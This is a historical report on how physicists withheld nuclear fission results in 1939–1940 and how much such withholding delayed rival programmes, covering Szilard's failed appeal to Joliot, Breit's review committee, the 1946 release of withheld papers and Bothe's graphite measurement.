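# Historical restrictions on scientific publication and how much they delayed rival programs

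## How withholding a result can delay a rival, and how the delay is measured

Anyone can read a published result, including scientists working for a hostile state. For that reason, scientists and governments have withheld results several times since the late 1930s. Physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission before the United States entered the Second World War. After the war, American law made much nuclear research secret, and governments treated cryptography in much the same way. In the 1980s, American officials also tried to restrict research that was not secret. Each time, the aim was to delay a rival (usually another state, though it could be a group or a firm) in reaching some capability.

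Withholding a result could delay a rival by years if the rival is stuck without it, but hardly at all if the rival would have ignored the paper or finds the same thing a month later. Telling these cases apart requires estimating what would have happened if the result had been published, which nobody can observe directly.

In this report, withholding means not publishing a result that would otherwise have appeared openly. President Reagan's directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) distinguishes "fundamental research", whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, from industrial design and production, whose results firms and governments ordinarily keep to themselves. Keeping a factory's drawings secret is therefore not withholding, because nobody would have published them anyway.

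### Ways of keeping a result out of print

The least restrictive method is voluntary restraint, in which scientists, editors or firms agree to withhold results without being legally required to. The Congressional Research Service (2006), in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, gives the wartime physicists as its example. Such an agreement binds only those who join it, and one unwilling laboratory can break it. Journals can also screen papers. In 2003 a group of 32 editors of leading scientific journals issued a joint policy on papers that someone might misuse, and editors of *Infection and Immunity* asked for changes to a paper on botulinum toxin before printing it. Review at this stage comes late, because the work is already done and colleagues may well have heard about it.

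Classification legally restricts information to people the state has cleared. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) calls it the most stringent American control because it governs all access to the information, not just publication or communication with foreigners. The government could generally classify only information it owned, controlled or had paid for. Information about nuclear weapons was the exception because it is "born classified" under the Atomic Energy Act, even when a private researcher produces it without government help.

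Officials can also restrict unclassified work. They can require an export licence for technical data, write a right of prepublication review into a research contract, or limit what foreign visitors may see. Even sharing technical data with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. But the National Academies panel thought that using export rules to stop an American from publishing in a domestic journal, which a rival could subscribe to, might well be unconstitutional. A research contract can instead give the funder the right to block publication.

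### The physics that the fission cases need

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus by a neutron, an uncharged particle found in nuclei. It releases energy and more neutrons. If those neutrons split further nuclei, the result is a chain reaction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Full-Text Glossary* defines the reaction as self-sustaining when fission releases at least as many neutrons in a given time as the system loses by escape or by absorption in material that does not fission.

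Slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones, so a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. Physicists express the chance of absorption as an area, the capture cross section. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) compares it to the wall of a barn, which is twice as likely to be hit if it is twice as large. The unit is the barn, 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres, and good moderators have values of a few thousandths of a barn, or millibarns (mb). Pure carbon has a capture cross section of about 3.2 mb. Boron's is 767 barns, so one boron atom per million carbon atoms raises the graphite's capture by about a quarter. Whether graphite would work as a moderator therefore depended on a small number that impurities could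 easily raise, which is why one laboratory's measurement of it could be worth hiding.

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. Only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which a uranium bomb needs in concentrated form. The two are chemically identical, and separating them took about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). A bomb can also use plutonium-239, which forms in a reactor when some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it from the uranium. A large enough reactor can therefore supply bomb material, which gave papers about moderators a military use that was not apparent from their titles.

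### An accounting of delay

*Security Classification of Information*, a guide to the American system, describes classification as a way to "buy time". That time ends when the adversary makes the discovery independently, someone reveals it by accident, a spy or leaker passes it on, or the government declassifies it. The guide calls this period "lead time", which differs from "lead" as used below. Lead time alone doesn't measure how much a rival was delayed, because it counts how long the rival goes without the result but not whether the rival had any use for it during that time.

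The following table uses this reference's own accounting method and invented numbers. It counts the delay from the day the result would have appeared in print.

| Quantity | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| K | Time until the rival first gets the result, by independent discovery, theft or leak | 36 months |
| s (slack) | Time that would have passed after publication before the rival needed the result | 30 months |
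| D (delay) | max(0, K − s) | 6 months |
| A | Time the rival gains because the silence alerts it | 2 months |
| C | Time the leader loses because secrecy slows its own work | 3 months |
| Change in the leader's lead | D − A − C | +1 month |

Suppose a laboratory measures some property of a reactor material and locks the number away, and a spy delivers it to the rival three years later. The rival, however, has no pure material to build with and would not have had any for thirty months, even with the paper lying on its desk. Three years of secrecy have cost it six months. Meanwhile the author's disappearance from the journals has persuaded the rival's government to fund its programme two months sooner, and the leader's own engineers, who lacked clearance to see the measurement, have spent three months repeating it. The leader comes out one month ahead. Had the spy been six months quicker,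 D would be zero and the leader would be five months worse off than if it had simply published. (If the leader itself publishes or declassifies before the rival gets the result any other way, K ends there.)

Estimates of K differ. The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel advising the Pentagon, made what it called a guess that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and it advised against counting on more than one year for anything vital. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, thought such pessimism contradicted the facts and cited a method of detecting submarines that had stayed secret through years of work. Both could be right, since K depends heavily on what else people know. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, and in the next five years or so, by Ord's account, only one other person did. After news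 of fission got out in January 1939, three more physicists had the same idea independently within about a week.

K also depends on how many people hold the secret. *Security Classification of Information* models the probability that a disclosure reaches an adversary as proportional to that number, but suggests that for careless talk among project staff it is closer to proportional to the number's square. Sharing the secret with fewer people therefore lengthens K, but it also raises C, because fewer of the leader's own people can use the result or catch its mistakes.

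Slack is easy to overlook because it leaves little evidence. In 1940 an American group published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, over the protests of colleagues who saw its relevance to a bomb. Ord reports that the Soviets used the article only in 1943, after their spies had drawn their attention to plutonium. The slack was therefore about three years. If the Americans had suppressed the paper and kept the discovery secret for two years, the Soviet programme would have lost no time.

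As for A, Soviet scientists inferred in 1940 that an American bomb project existed because well-known names had vanished from the journals. C is harder to estimate. The Defense Science Board credited the 1946 release of wartime research with greatly increasing the American lead in microwave electronics and computing, and said that reactor research sped up markedly after declassification in the mid-1950s. These judgements come from experienced people (Edward Teller was on the panel) and make it hard to set C at zero, but the report doesn't compare those fields with any others, and they had other reasons to grow.

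### What it means for a result to be on the path

Slack depends on everything else the rival has to get done. Ord has drawn a diagram of the prerequisites for an atomic bomb, in which all vertically stacked boxes are required but only one of any set of side-by-side boxes is needed. A bomb requires the basic concepts (fission and the chain reaction), a major political commitment and the development work itself, which can use either uranium-235 or plutonium. The uranium route needs the idea of a fast-neutron bomb, natural uranium, a method of separating the isotopes and a fairly simple gun-type design. The plutonium route needs a good reactor layout with either graphite or heavy water as the moderator, uranium, chemical separation and an implosion design, which was very difficult.

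A result is on a rival's path if the rival needs it for a step in the approach it is following and does not have it yet. The properties of graphite are on the path of a programme building a graphite reactor, but not of one pursuing isotope separation. Withholding them from the second programme gains nothing unless it changes its approach. Even a result on the path has slack if another step will take longer. For example, a missing measurement does not delay a programme that still has no uranium.

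Ord's diagram has limits, most of which he points out himself. It does not show the order in which things have to happen, or the looser ways in which work on one route helps another, as reactors helped physicists understand uranium for the uranium bomb. His difficulty ratings for the boxes are his own judgement, based partly on which countries failed at what. One rating relies on the usual story of a German graphite error, which Park and colleagues dispute.

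It does explain why the delays from several withheld results can't be added up. Suppose a rival needs two results in month 12 (the numbers are again invented), and secrecy holds one back until month 20 and the other until month 22. The individual delays are eight and ten months, but the total delay is ten months because the rival was waiting for both results at once. Delays add only when the rival can't start on the second problem until it has solved the first.

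When the rival has alternative routes, adding up the delays from each withheld result can instead understate the total. For example, a rival might have two routes that would finish in months 40 and 42, with a withheld result on either one delaying that route by six months. Withholding only the first result delays the rival by two months, because it finishes by the second route. Withholding only the second causes no delay, but withholding both causes a delay of six months. All of these figures assume that the secrets come out separately, but one well-placed spy can end K for a dozen results on the same day.

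### Why a lead is not evidence of delay

The lead is the time between the leader reaching a capability and the rival reaching it. It is easy to look up, but it doesn't by itself show how much secrecy delayed the rival. By Ord's dates, the United States had a fission bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. British scientists had worked inside the American project, and the Soviets had stolen thousands of pages from it. Both countries knew a great deal, yet the Soviet Union took four years and Britain took seven. Missing information probably explains little of that difference.

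Rivals also differ in money, materials, skill and political commitment. The American programme spent three years under a badly run committee. When Britain sent its MAUD report, which set out how a bomb could work, the committee's head filed it away without showing it to his scientists, and a physicist flew in from Britain to find out why nobody had answered. Once the government committed itself, it spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three. The Soviets were short of uranium. In 1943 they had a couple of tonnes, but a graphite reactor needed about fifty. The head of their programme thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. Rivals also lack some tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice rather than from documents, and they would lack it even if the leader published.

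Even when a missing result clearly held a rival back, the length of the delay can be uncertain. Szilard worked out in July 1939 that lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice through the moderator make a far better reactor than a uniform mixture. Soviet physicists considered only uniform mixtures, and concluded in 1940 that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which seemed to put it out of reach. In 1943 they learned through espionage that the Americans and British were working with natural uranium, and they found the lattice almost at once. The missing idea probably delayed them by a good deal less than those three years, because the German invasion in 1941 had pushed their nuclear work far down the list of priorities and they hardly had the uranium to build a reactor.

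## How physicists came to hold back fission results, 1939–1940

Szilard was asking physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He had come to England in 1933 to escape the Nazi persecution of Jews. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Spencer Weart's history based on the participants' papers and on interviews, describes a plan that Szilard had formed by 1935 and explained in a letter to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford. Nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share any results in the dangerous area only with each other. Szilard had also patented his ideas, because he had no other way to control their use, and had persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret.

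The leading British physicists were not interested. They thought Szilard's chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They suspected that he wanted the patent for the money. They also saw secrecy as foreign to science and thought it would slow research and shield mistakes from criticism. By the end of 1938 Szilard had nearly given up too. On 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. Five weeks later he cancelled that letter, after hearing that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had split uranium.

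### The attempt of spring 1939

Szilard was in the United States when he heard about fission in January 1939. He expected Frédéric Joliot in Paris and Enrico Fermi in New York to think of looking for the neutrons that a chain reaction would need. Joliot had shared a Nobel Prize with his wife, Irène Curie, for making ordinary elements radioactive. Fermi had left Fascist Italy and had just arrived at Columbia University.

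Fermi had already thought of a chain reaction. In reminiscences taped years later and included in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that the matter should stay secret. Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him for a number, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent wasn't remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi were both trying to be conservative, but that Fermi did so by playing down the possibility, while he did so by assuming it would happen and taking precautions.

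Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February 1939, but the copies in their correspondence contain no definite request. He explained that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction and perhaps very dangerous bombs might follow. He said that some physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep such results out of the journals, and that he would cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but he did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that Szilard's group had dropped the idea. In mid-March *Nature* printed their finding that fission releases neutrons.

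Szilard and Walter Zinn had seen the same neutrons at Columbia on 3 March, and Fermi's group soon confirmed them by a different method. The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. They finished their papers on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. A few days later, in Washington, Szilard and Edward Teller tried to persuade Fermi to withhold the papers. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would go along with the majority, and he had arranged for the journal to delay the papers indefinitely when the three men heard about the French note.

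Fermi now thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, and they left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department. While Pegram thought about it, Szilard and his friends tried to get everyone else to agree to a delay. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and close friend of Halban's, signed a telegram to Halban on 31 March asking whether Joliot would also delay publication. Its terms were more practical than anything Szilard had proposed. Authors would go on sending papers to journals, which would certify who had found what first, but the journals would hold off printing until it was certain that no harm would follow. In the meantime, authors would share manuscripts with cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

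Weisskopf also cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, and Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian friend of Szilard's, wrote to Paul Dirac in Cambridge. Blackett and his colleague John Cockcroft promptly agreed to support the plan, and they expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. In Washington, a group at the Carnegie Institution that had also been studying neutrons from uranium promised to withhold future papers. John Tate agreed to take part too, and as editor of the *Physical Review* he handled nearly all important American physics papers. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep the secret. He drafted a letter telling his institute to check with him before publishing anything, but apparently didn't send it immediately.

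Around 5 April, the French physicists Joliot, Halban and Kowarski answered that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press already knew of the Carnegie group's work. Szilard cabled back that this work was harmless and that the Carnegie group had promised to cooperate. Joliot replied that he had studied the question and thought they should publish now.

Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too, partly, according to Szilard's reminiscences, because of a mistake. Rabi had visited the University of Illinois, found that Maurice Goldhaber knew about the Columbia experiments, and concluded that the results were already circulating. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy. Weart adds that Pegram didn't know how many people outside France had agreed to withhold results. The Columbia papers appeared in the *Physical Review* on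 15 April.

### Why one refusal was enough

Weart thinks the scheme came "within an inch of success". That seems generous, given that Fermi had only reluctantly agreed to hold back his paper and Pegram had not made up his mind. But most of the people asked did say yes, and some of Joliot's reasons for refusing would apply to any such agreement.

Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy in principle. He and his colleagues also wanted the honour of being first. They hoped to develop nuclear power for industry, which would cost a great deal, and feared they would struggle to raise the money if others published the discoveries before them. Delaying a paper could therefore set back their work. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Spencer Weart's Interview* (2018), the historian describes French scientists as constantly looking for patrons. Joliot's team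 later offered the Belgian company that owned the Congo's uranium a share in its patents in return for some of the metal.

They also doubted that everyone would keep such an unprecedented bargain. As far as they knew, its only promoters were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia physics. Weart suggests that they would have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it. Fermi did write, but he didn't mention secrecy, which must have made Szilard's letter look like a private venture. Even if every laboratory complied, the French thought that manuscripts passing around four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union. The danger also seemed distant, because they imagined a bomb as a mass of natural uranium weighing tons, and they were right that nobody was going to build one of those soon.

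The press release that the French complained about in their first cable was misleading. On 24 February, Science Service, an American news agency, had announced that Richard Roberts and his colleagues at the Carnegie Institution had seen neutrons from uranium. The radioactive fragments emitted these neutrons some seconds after fission, and there were too few of them to sustain a chain reaction. On 16 March the agency described the French discovery as a confirmation of Roberts's. The French had very likely seen this second release, which made it look as though Roberts had beaten them to the discovery and the secret was already out in America.

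It probably didn't decide the matter, however, because Joliot's answer stayed the same after Szilard's cable corrected the mistake. In a letter of 19 April, Joliot complained more broadly that journals and newspapers in France and abroad were already explaining what fission could do. He said he supported an agreement in principle, but that it would have to cover every laboratory capable of taking up the question. Taken literally, that included laboratories in Germany, the country the agreement was meant to slow.

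Joliot had a point, though, because each member of such an agreement gives up credit and benefits only if the others also stay silent. If Joliot published the number of neutrons per fission, German physicists could read it, and Columbia would lose its priority by staying silent without delaying anyone. On the American side, Wigner told Dirac that the matter was urgent because American scientists would lose out if they held back papers while scientists elsewhere published.

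Szilard still wanted Columbia to withhold its results. The March note had shown only that fission released some neutrons. The number released per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction could run, was still unpublished. He argued that if Columbia kept withholding its results, Joliot would have to do the same, because otherwise Columbia would have access to both groups' work and Joliot only to his own.

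Szilard was right that there was still a secret worth keeping, but his threat was weaker than he thought. Joliot's group got its own figure for the number of neutrons within weeks and without help from New York, so missing the American papers would have done it little harm. The group wanted to be first, which would have been easier if the Americans didn't publish. Carrying out the threat also required the Columbia physicists to agree, and Fermi wanted to publish. Even if the pressure had eventually worked, every French paper published in the meantime would have reached German readers.

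Part of the argument was tested the following winter. Early in 1940 Szilard read a paper by Joliot on a mixture of uranium and water, and calculated from its data that the mixture came very close to sustaining a chain reaction. He had not been able to conclude this from a similar experiment of his own with Fermi and Herbert Anderson. He thought that replacing the water with graphite should be enough to sustain the reaction, and he wrote this up but withheld the paper. The Americans then had both results and the French had only their own, as Szilard had predicted, and the French stayed committed to heavy water as their moderator. But withholding the paper gave Szilard no leverage over Joliot, who didn't know it existed.

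### What followed the April paper

On 7 April the French sent *Nature* their estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, and it appeared on 22 April. The true value is about 2.5. Columbia's estimate of about two had made a chain reaction look only barely possible. The French overestimate made the prospect look better than it was, and many physicists now took it seriously.

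In Weart's account, physicists then began warning their governments. George Thomson in Britain decided to alert the authorities and began experimenting with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and at the same time Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth independently wrote to the War Office. Soviet physicists also wrote to their Academy of Sciences about uranium around then, perhaps for the same reason. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union, and that Szilard's effort had "failed disastrously".

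That is probably too strong. Weart relies on a later history for the German letters and doesn't quote them, so it is hard to tell how much the French figure influenced their writers. They had other reasons to write. Two of their countrymen had discovered fission, and Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) find in *Nuclear Fission* that people recognised it almost at once as a likely way of "harnessing the atom". The February press release had headlined an explosive chain reaction and quoted Fermi on the possibility. After the March note appeared, any physicist wondering whether a chain reaction would run knew what to measure. The Columbia papers also came out a week before the April paper, though they would have been withheld if Joliot had agreed.

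Other laboratories were less likely to discover the fission neutrons independently than the French believed. Weart finds that only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, though the French and Fermi both assumed that laboratories everywhere were looking for the neutrons. Detecting them took ingenuity, a strong radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions, and counting them was harder still. Szilard and Zinn detected them in an afternoon, but they used an instrument Zinn had already built and a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with a $2,000 loan. If both groups had kept quiet from February onwards, German physicists might not have had the result for many months.

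By April that chance had gone, and Joliot could withhold only the number of neutrons released per fission. Withholding it would probably have delayed the start of German research by a few months at most, because war broke out a little over four months after the paper appeared, and officials on all sides then had good reason to listen to physicists with ideas for weapons. This is a guess about when research would have started. It might not have delayed a bomb at all, since slack later in the programme could have absorbed a few lost months.

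The word "disastrously" also leaves out publication's effect on Britain. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working there, calculated that a bomb would need pounds of uranium-235, not tons of natural uranium. In the interview for the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the same historian says that the Americans learned this only from the British. It isn't clear whether Thomson's early start hastened that discovery, but the paper alerted both sides, so it can't be counted only as a loss to one of them.

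On 5 July 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that nobody had yet raised the really dangerous questions, and that it might be possible later to stop certain kinds of publication as "a sort of second line of defense". He had one such question in mind, or soon would, and in the same few days he wrote to Fermi that uranium and graphite looked promising and that they should hurry.

### Withholding one paper at a time

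After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission and on anything else of military interest. Physicists in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, kept publishing almost as before. Szilard seems not to have known that the French had stopped. In April 1940 he drafted letters that asked whether Joliot had changed his publication policy and mentioned reports that Germany was withholding uranium work from publication.

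Szilard had hoped that the American government would take charge of holding back results. After Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, the president appointed a uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard told Briggs that physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves should be compensated if they had to give up publishing, and suggested adding to their salaries, perhaps from a special fund. But the committee did very little. When it met on 27 April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

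In February Szilard had already sent the *Physical Review* his calculations for a reactor of uranium and graphite, and had asked Tate to delay printing them until further notice. He was also using the paper to put pressure on the government, though Weart presents the delay as simple restraint. He and Einstein had agreed to tell officials that the paper would appear unless the government asked him to hold it back and took some action on uranium. Einstein made this point in a letter of 7 March, which an intermediary forwarded to Roosevelt. Szilard recalls in a draft of his memoirs, *America 1938 through November 1940*, that this led to another meeting of the committee, which asked him to defer publication.

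In late April Szilard persuaded Anderson, then a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis on neutron absorption in uranium that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile been measuring the capture cross section of carbon, and it turned out to be extremely small, which meant that graphite could work as a moderator. When Szilard suggested keeping the value secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. The next time Szilard dropped in, Fermi told him that Pegram had been to see him and thought that the value should not appear. Fermi gave way. (The next section takes up whether the number would have helped Germany.)

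At the end of May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper called "Atomic Energy from U238" and asked whether he should publish it. Turner had predicted that a reactor would turn uranium-238, in a few steps, into a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of this. Szilard answered at once that his own paper was secret, and his wording implied an official policy, though none yet existed. Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing his paper.

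Then on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reporting that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces neptunium. This was the first step in the chain that Turner had agreed to keep quiet about. Toby Ord's account of the bomb's development says they published over their colleagues' protests, but Weart says the protests came afterwards, some from as far away as Britain. McMillan and Abelson were working on elements heavier than uranium and published without defying anyone, since they had not seen what their result had to do with fission.

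Their letter showed a weakness in letting authors decide what to withhold. Turner held back his paper because he wondered whether it was dangerous and knew whom to ask. Even a public-spirited author can't withhold a result for being important if he doesn't know that it is, so someone who knows the wider problem has to read papers before they are published.

### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already proposed a committee to control what American journals printed. He had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard and Wigner, and he made the proposal in the physical sciences division of the National Research Council, where he had a seat because he had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official account of the bomb project, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts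 it around the beginning of June. Both dates are before the neptunium letter appeared, so the protests didn't prompt the proposal, though they helped Breit's committee along.

Breit recalled in a telephone interview (AIP, *Gregory Breit*, 1975) that some members at the meeting were sceptical of the idea, including Lee DuBridge, who later told him that he had been wrong. The Council set up a general committee for all fields of military interest. Smyth names Luther Eisenhart, a Princeton mathematician, as its chairman, but Breit remembered Frank Jewett in that role. Breit led the subcommittee on uranium, which he described as being about isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. Its other members included Pegram, Briggs, Wigner and the chemist Harold Urey. Szilard was not a member, which Breit attributed to prejudice against him.

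According to Smyth, an editor who was unsure whether a paper should appear sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually circulated it to the whole subcommittee and then told the editor what they had decided. The subcommittee approved harmless papers for publication and limited sensitive ones to a small number of people working on the subject. Nobody had legal power to enforce a decision, and the readers had no official clearance.

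To protect the authors' credit, Breit told editors that he expected the papers to appear eventually, in a book or some other form. Each would carry its original date and an acknowledgement of the author's public spirit. This plan cost much less than Szilard's salary fund and addressed the same problem, at least for authors who could wait.

According to Weart, Breit had complete control within a few weeks over what American physicists published on fission. Smyth calls the arrangement very successful and praises the country's scientists for cooperating. He adds that war work soon absorbed most physicists and that the committee then had hardly any papers to review. In November 1940 the government gave Columbia its first sizeable contract for this research, worth $40,000, and other universities followed. It is therefore hard to say how long voluntary restraint alone would have lasted, since the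 committee relied on it for a year or so, while more and more of the possible authors were going to work for the government.

### What was secret and what was already known

In 1940, a physicist could learn a great deal about fission from published work. Turner published a 30-page review of the subject in *Reviews of Modern Physics* that January, a few months before he wrote to Szilard. The review has 133 references, according to the Science Bookstore's *Turner's Bibliographic Review of Nuclear Fission 1934-1940* (2013). The table lists the main published results alongside those that physicists withheld.

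| Result | Found by | Published at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons can split uranium | Hahn and Strassmann; Meitner and Frisch | Yes, early 1939 |
| Fission releases neutrons | Joliot's group; two groups at Columbia | Yes, March and April 1939 |
| The number of neutrons per fission, roughly | The same groups | Yes, April 1939 |
| Uranium-235 is the isotope that undergoes fission | Bohr and Wheeler | Yes, 1939 |
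| Uranium bombarded with neutrons produces neptunium | McMillan and Abelson | Yes, June 1940 |
| A reactor of uranium and graphite should work | Szilard, February 1940 | No |
| Measurements of neutron absorption in uranium | Anderson, by April 1940 | No |
| Carbon absorbs very few neutrons | Anderson and Fermi, spring 1940 | No |
| A reactor would make a new fissionable element | Turner, May 1940 | No |
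| A bomb needs only an obtainable amount of uranium-235 | Frisch and Peierls, spring 1940 | No |
| Element 94 (plutonium) detected and confirmed | Seaborg and colleagues, early 1941 | No |

Frisch and Peierls's result doesn't quite belong in the table, because they took it straight to the British government, which was already at war. The other withheld results are American and, except for the discovery of plutonium, all date from four months of 1940.

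Any competent physicist could see from the published results that a chain reaction was worth investigating. The withheld results were more specific. A reactor designer would have learned from them which cheap moderator to use, and weapons researchers would have learned why they might want a reactor. Szilard had set out in 1939 to hide the fact that fission releases neutrons. A year later, he and his colleagues were withholding the next few steps, which rival physicists already knew enough to look for.

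### The release in 1946

The *Physical Review* still had the papers when the war ended. On 5 March 1946 Tate wrote to Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, that he was sending 18 withheld letters and articles on nuclear physics to be printed, and gave him the chance to stop them. Condon replied three weeks later that more delay would only interfere with research, but that because of the "spy scare hysteria" he wanted Tate to check in every possible way. He suggested asking Richard Tolman, who had just finished running the committee on declassifying the Manhattan Project's work. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reproduces the exchange.

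Tate told Tolman that the authors all favoured publication. He thought the papers contained nothing that Smyth's published government history had not already indicated, and that by then it was probably too late to stop the letters. Tolman replied that an article belonged to its author and that neither the author nor the editor had any legal duty to consult anyone. But something in it might fall under the Espionage Act, he wrote, and a prudent editor would take advice. The file has no record of whether Tate did. Many of the papers came out in the April issue.

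Two of the withheld papers reported the discovery of plutonium. The first, *Radioactive Element 94 from Deuterons on Uranium* (1946), by Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, reached the journal on 28 January 1941. The journal printed that date with a note that the letter "was voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war". Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, so the five-year delay did not deprive them of credit. But the discoverers of plutonium were always going to be famous, and the same delay may have done more harm to a less prominent author.

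### What had changed since 1939

Breit's arrangement was much like the one in Weisskopf's telegram. In both, authors submitted papers as usual, but journals delayed printing them. Trusted colleagues read the manuscripts, and the submission date protected the authors' credit. So the terms don't explain why the earlier attempt failed and Breit's worked.

The war was the main reason that physicists who had published fission results in 1939 were willing to withhold them in 1940. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed a procedure for withholding papers six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis", although it was not yet fighting. German troops were then pursuing what remained of the French army. By the spring of 1940 the Americans had also heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working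 on uranium. Pegram, who had favored publication in 1939, now decided to withhold results. Joliot had also stopped publishing once France was at war.

The war also made it less risky to withhold results. In 1939 Joliot and Fermi each had good reason to fear that the other would publish first. By 1940 the French, British and German laboratories were no longer publishing their results, so an American could hold back a paper with little risk that a foreign laboratory would publish first. Joliot had said that an agreement must cover every laboratory able to work on the question. The war had nearly met that condition without an agreement, although Soviet physicists could still publish.

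Breit also needed fewer people to agree than Szilard's group, which had to persuade laboratories in four countries, and journals in several of them, within weeks and by cable. He needed the editors of American journals, and most of the important papers went through one of those journals. He was also writing on behalf of a committee of the National Research Council, whereas the French had received their request from refugees they had no reason to think anyone would follow.

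The committee could not hide that physicists were publishing less. The Academy publicly announced the voluntary censorship, and TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had so little new work to print that it came out once a month instead of twice. Foreign readers could also notice the gaps in the journals themselves, as Soviet physicists eventually did.

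## Whether the withheld results would have helped Germany

Of the results that American physicists withheld in 1940, Anderson and Fermi's value for the capture cross section of carbon is the one whose withholding most plausibly affected the war. German physicists relied on a measurement by Walther Bothe in Heidelberg that greatly overstated how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. They gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought that the American value could have led them to a different approach, and that if Columbia had published it, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed".

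Park and colleagues quote an interview in which the historian Richard Rhodes said that Bothe's measurement seemed to have been a mistake and might have diverted the German bomb programme. Reed's *Piles of piles* (2020) also calls the result an experimental error that turned Germany towards heavy water.

Germany was short of heavy water. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that Germany's last reactor experiment, in the spring of 1945, had about 1,400 kg of it, while the first American heavy-water reactor used about 6,300 kg. The German team hung 664 uranium cubes in the heavy water, according to *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* in Physics Today, but could not sustain a chain reaction. It is much less clear that Bothe had made a mistake that a figure published in an American journal would have corrected.

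### Bothe's measurement

Slow neutrons in graphite bounce from nucleus to nucleus until one of the nuclei absorbs them. Carbon absorbs so few that physicists usually measured the effect indirectly, by finding how far neutrons spread through a large block. This distance, the diffusion length, depends on how far a neutron travels on average between bounces, 1/(Nσₛ), and how far it travels in all before a nucleus absorbs it, 1/(Nσₐ). The square of the diffusion length is one third of the product of those two distances. Solving for the capture cross section gives:

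σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

Here σₐ is the capture cross section, N is the number of atoms per unit volume, σₛ is the scattering cross section (a measure of how readily a nucleus deflects a neutron) and L is the diffusion length. A short L means strong absorption, and halving L quadruples σₐ. An experimenter measures L and calculates N from the density, but has to take σₛ from someone else's experiment.

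In January 1941 Bothe and Peter Jensen built a sphere 110 cm across out of Siemens electrographite, which they thought was probably the purest carbon made in bulk. They put a neutron source in the middle, lowered the sphere into water and placed detectors 6 cm and 50 cm from the centre. Most of the slow neutrons they counted had slowed down inside the graphite and were no use for measuring absorption, so they repeated the measurement with cadmium around the sphere to block slow neutrons returning from the water. They subtracted the second count from the first to isolate the neutrons from the water, which were 1.36 times as dense at 50 cm as at 6 cm. From this ratio they calculated a diffusion length of 36 ± 2 cm.

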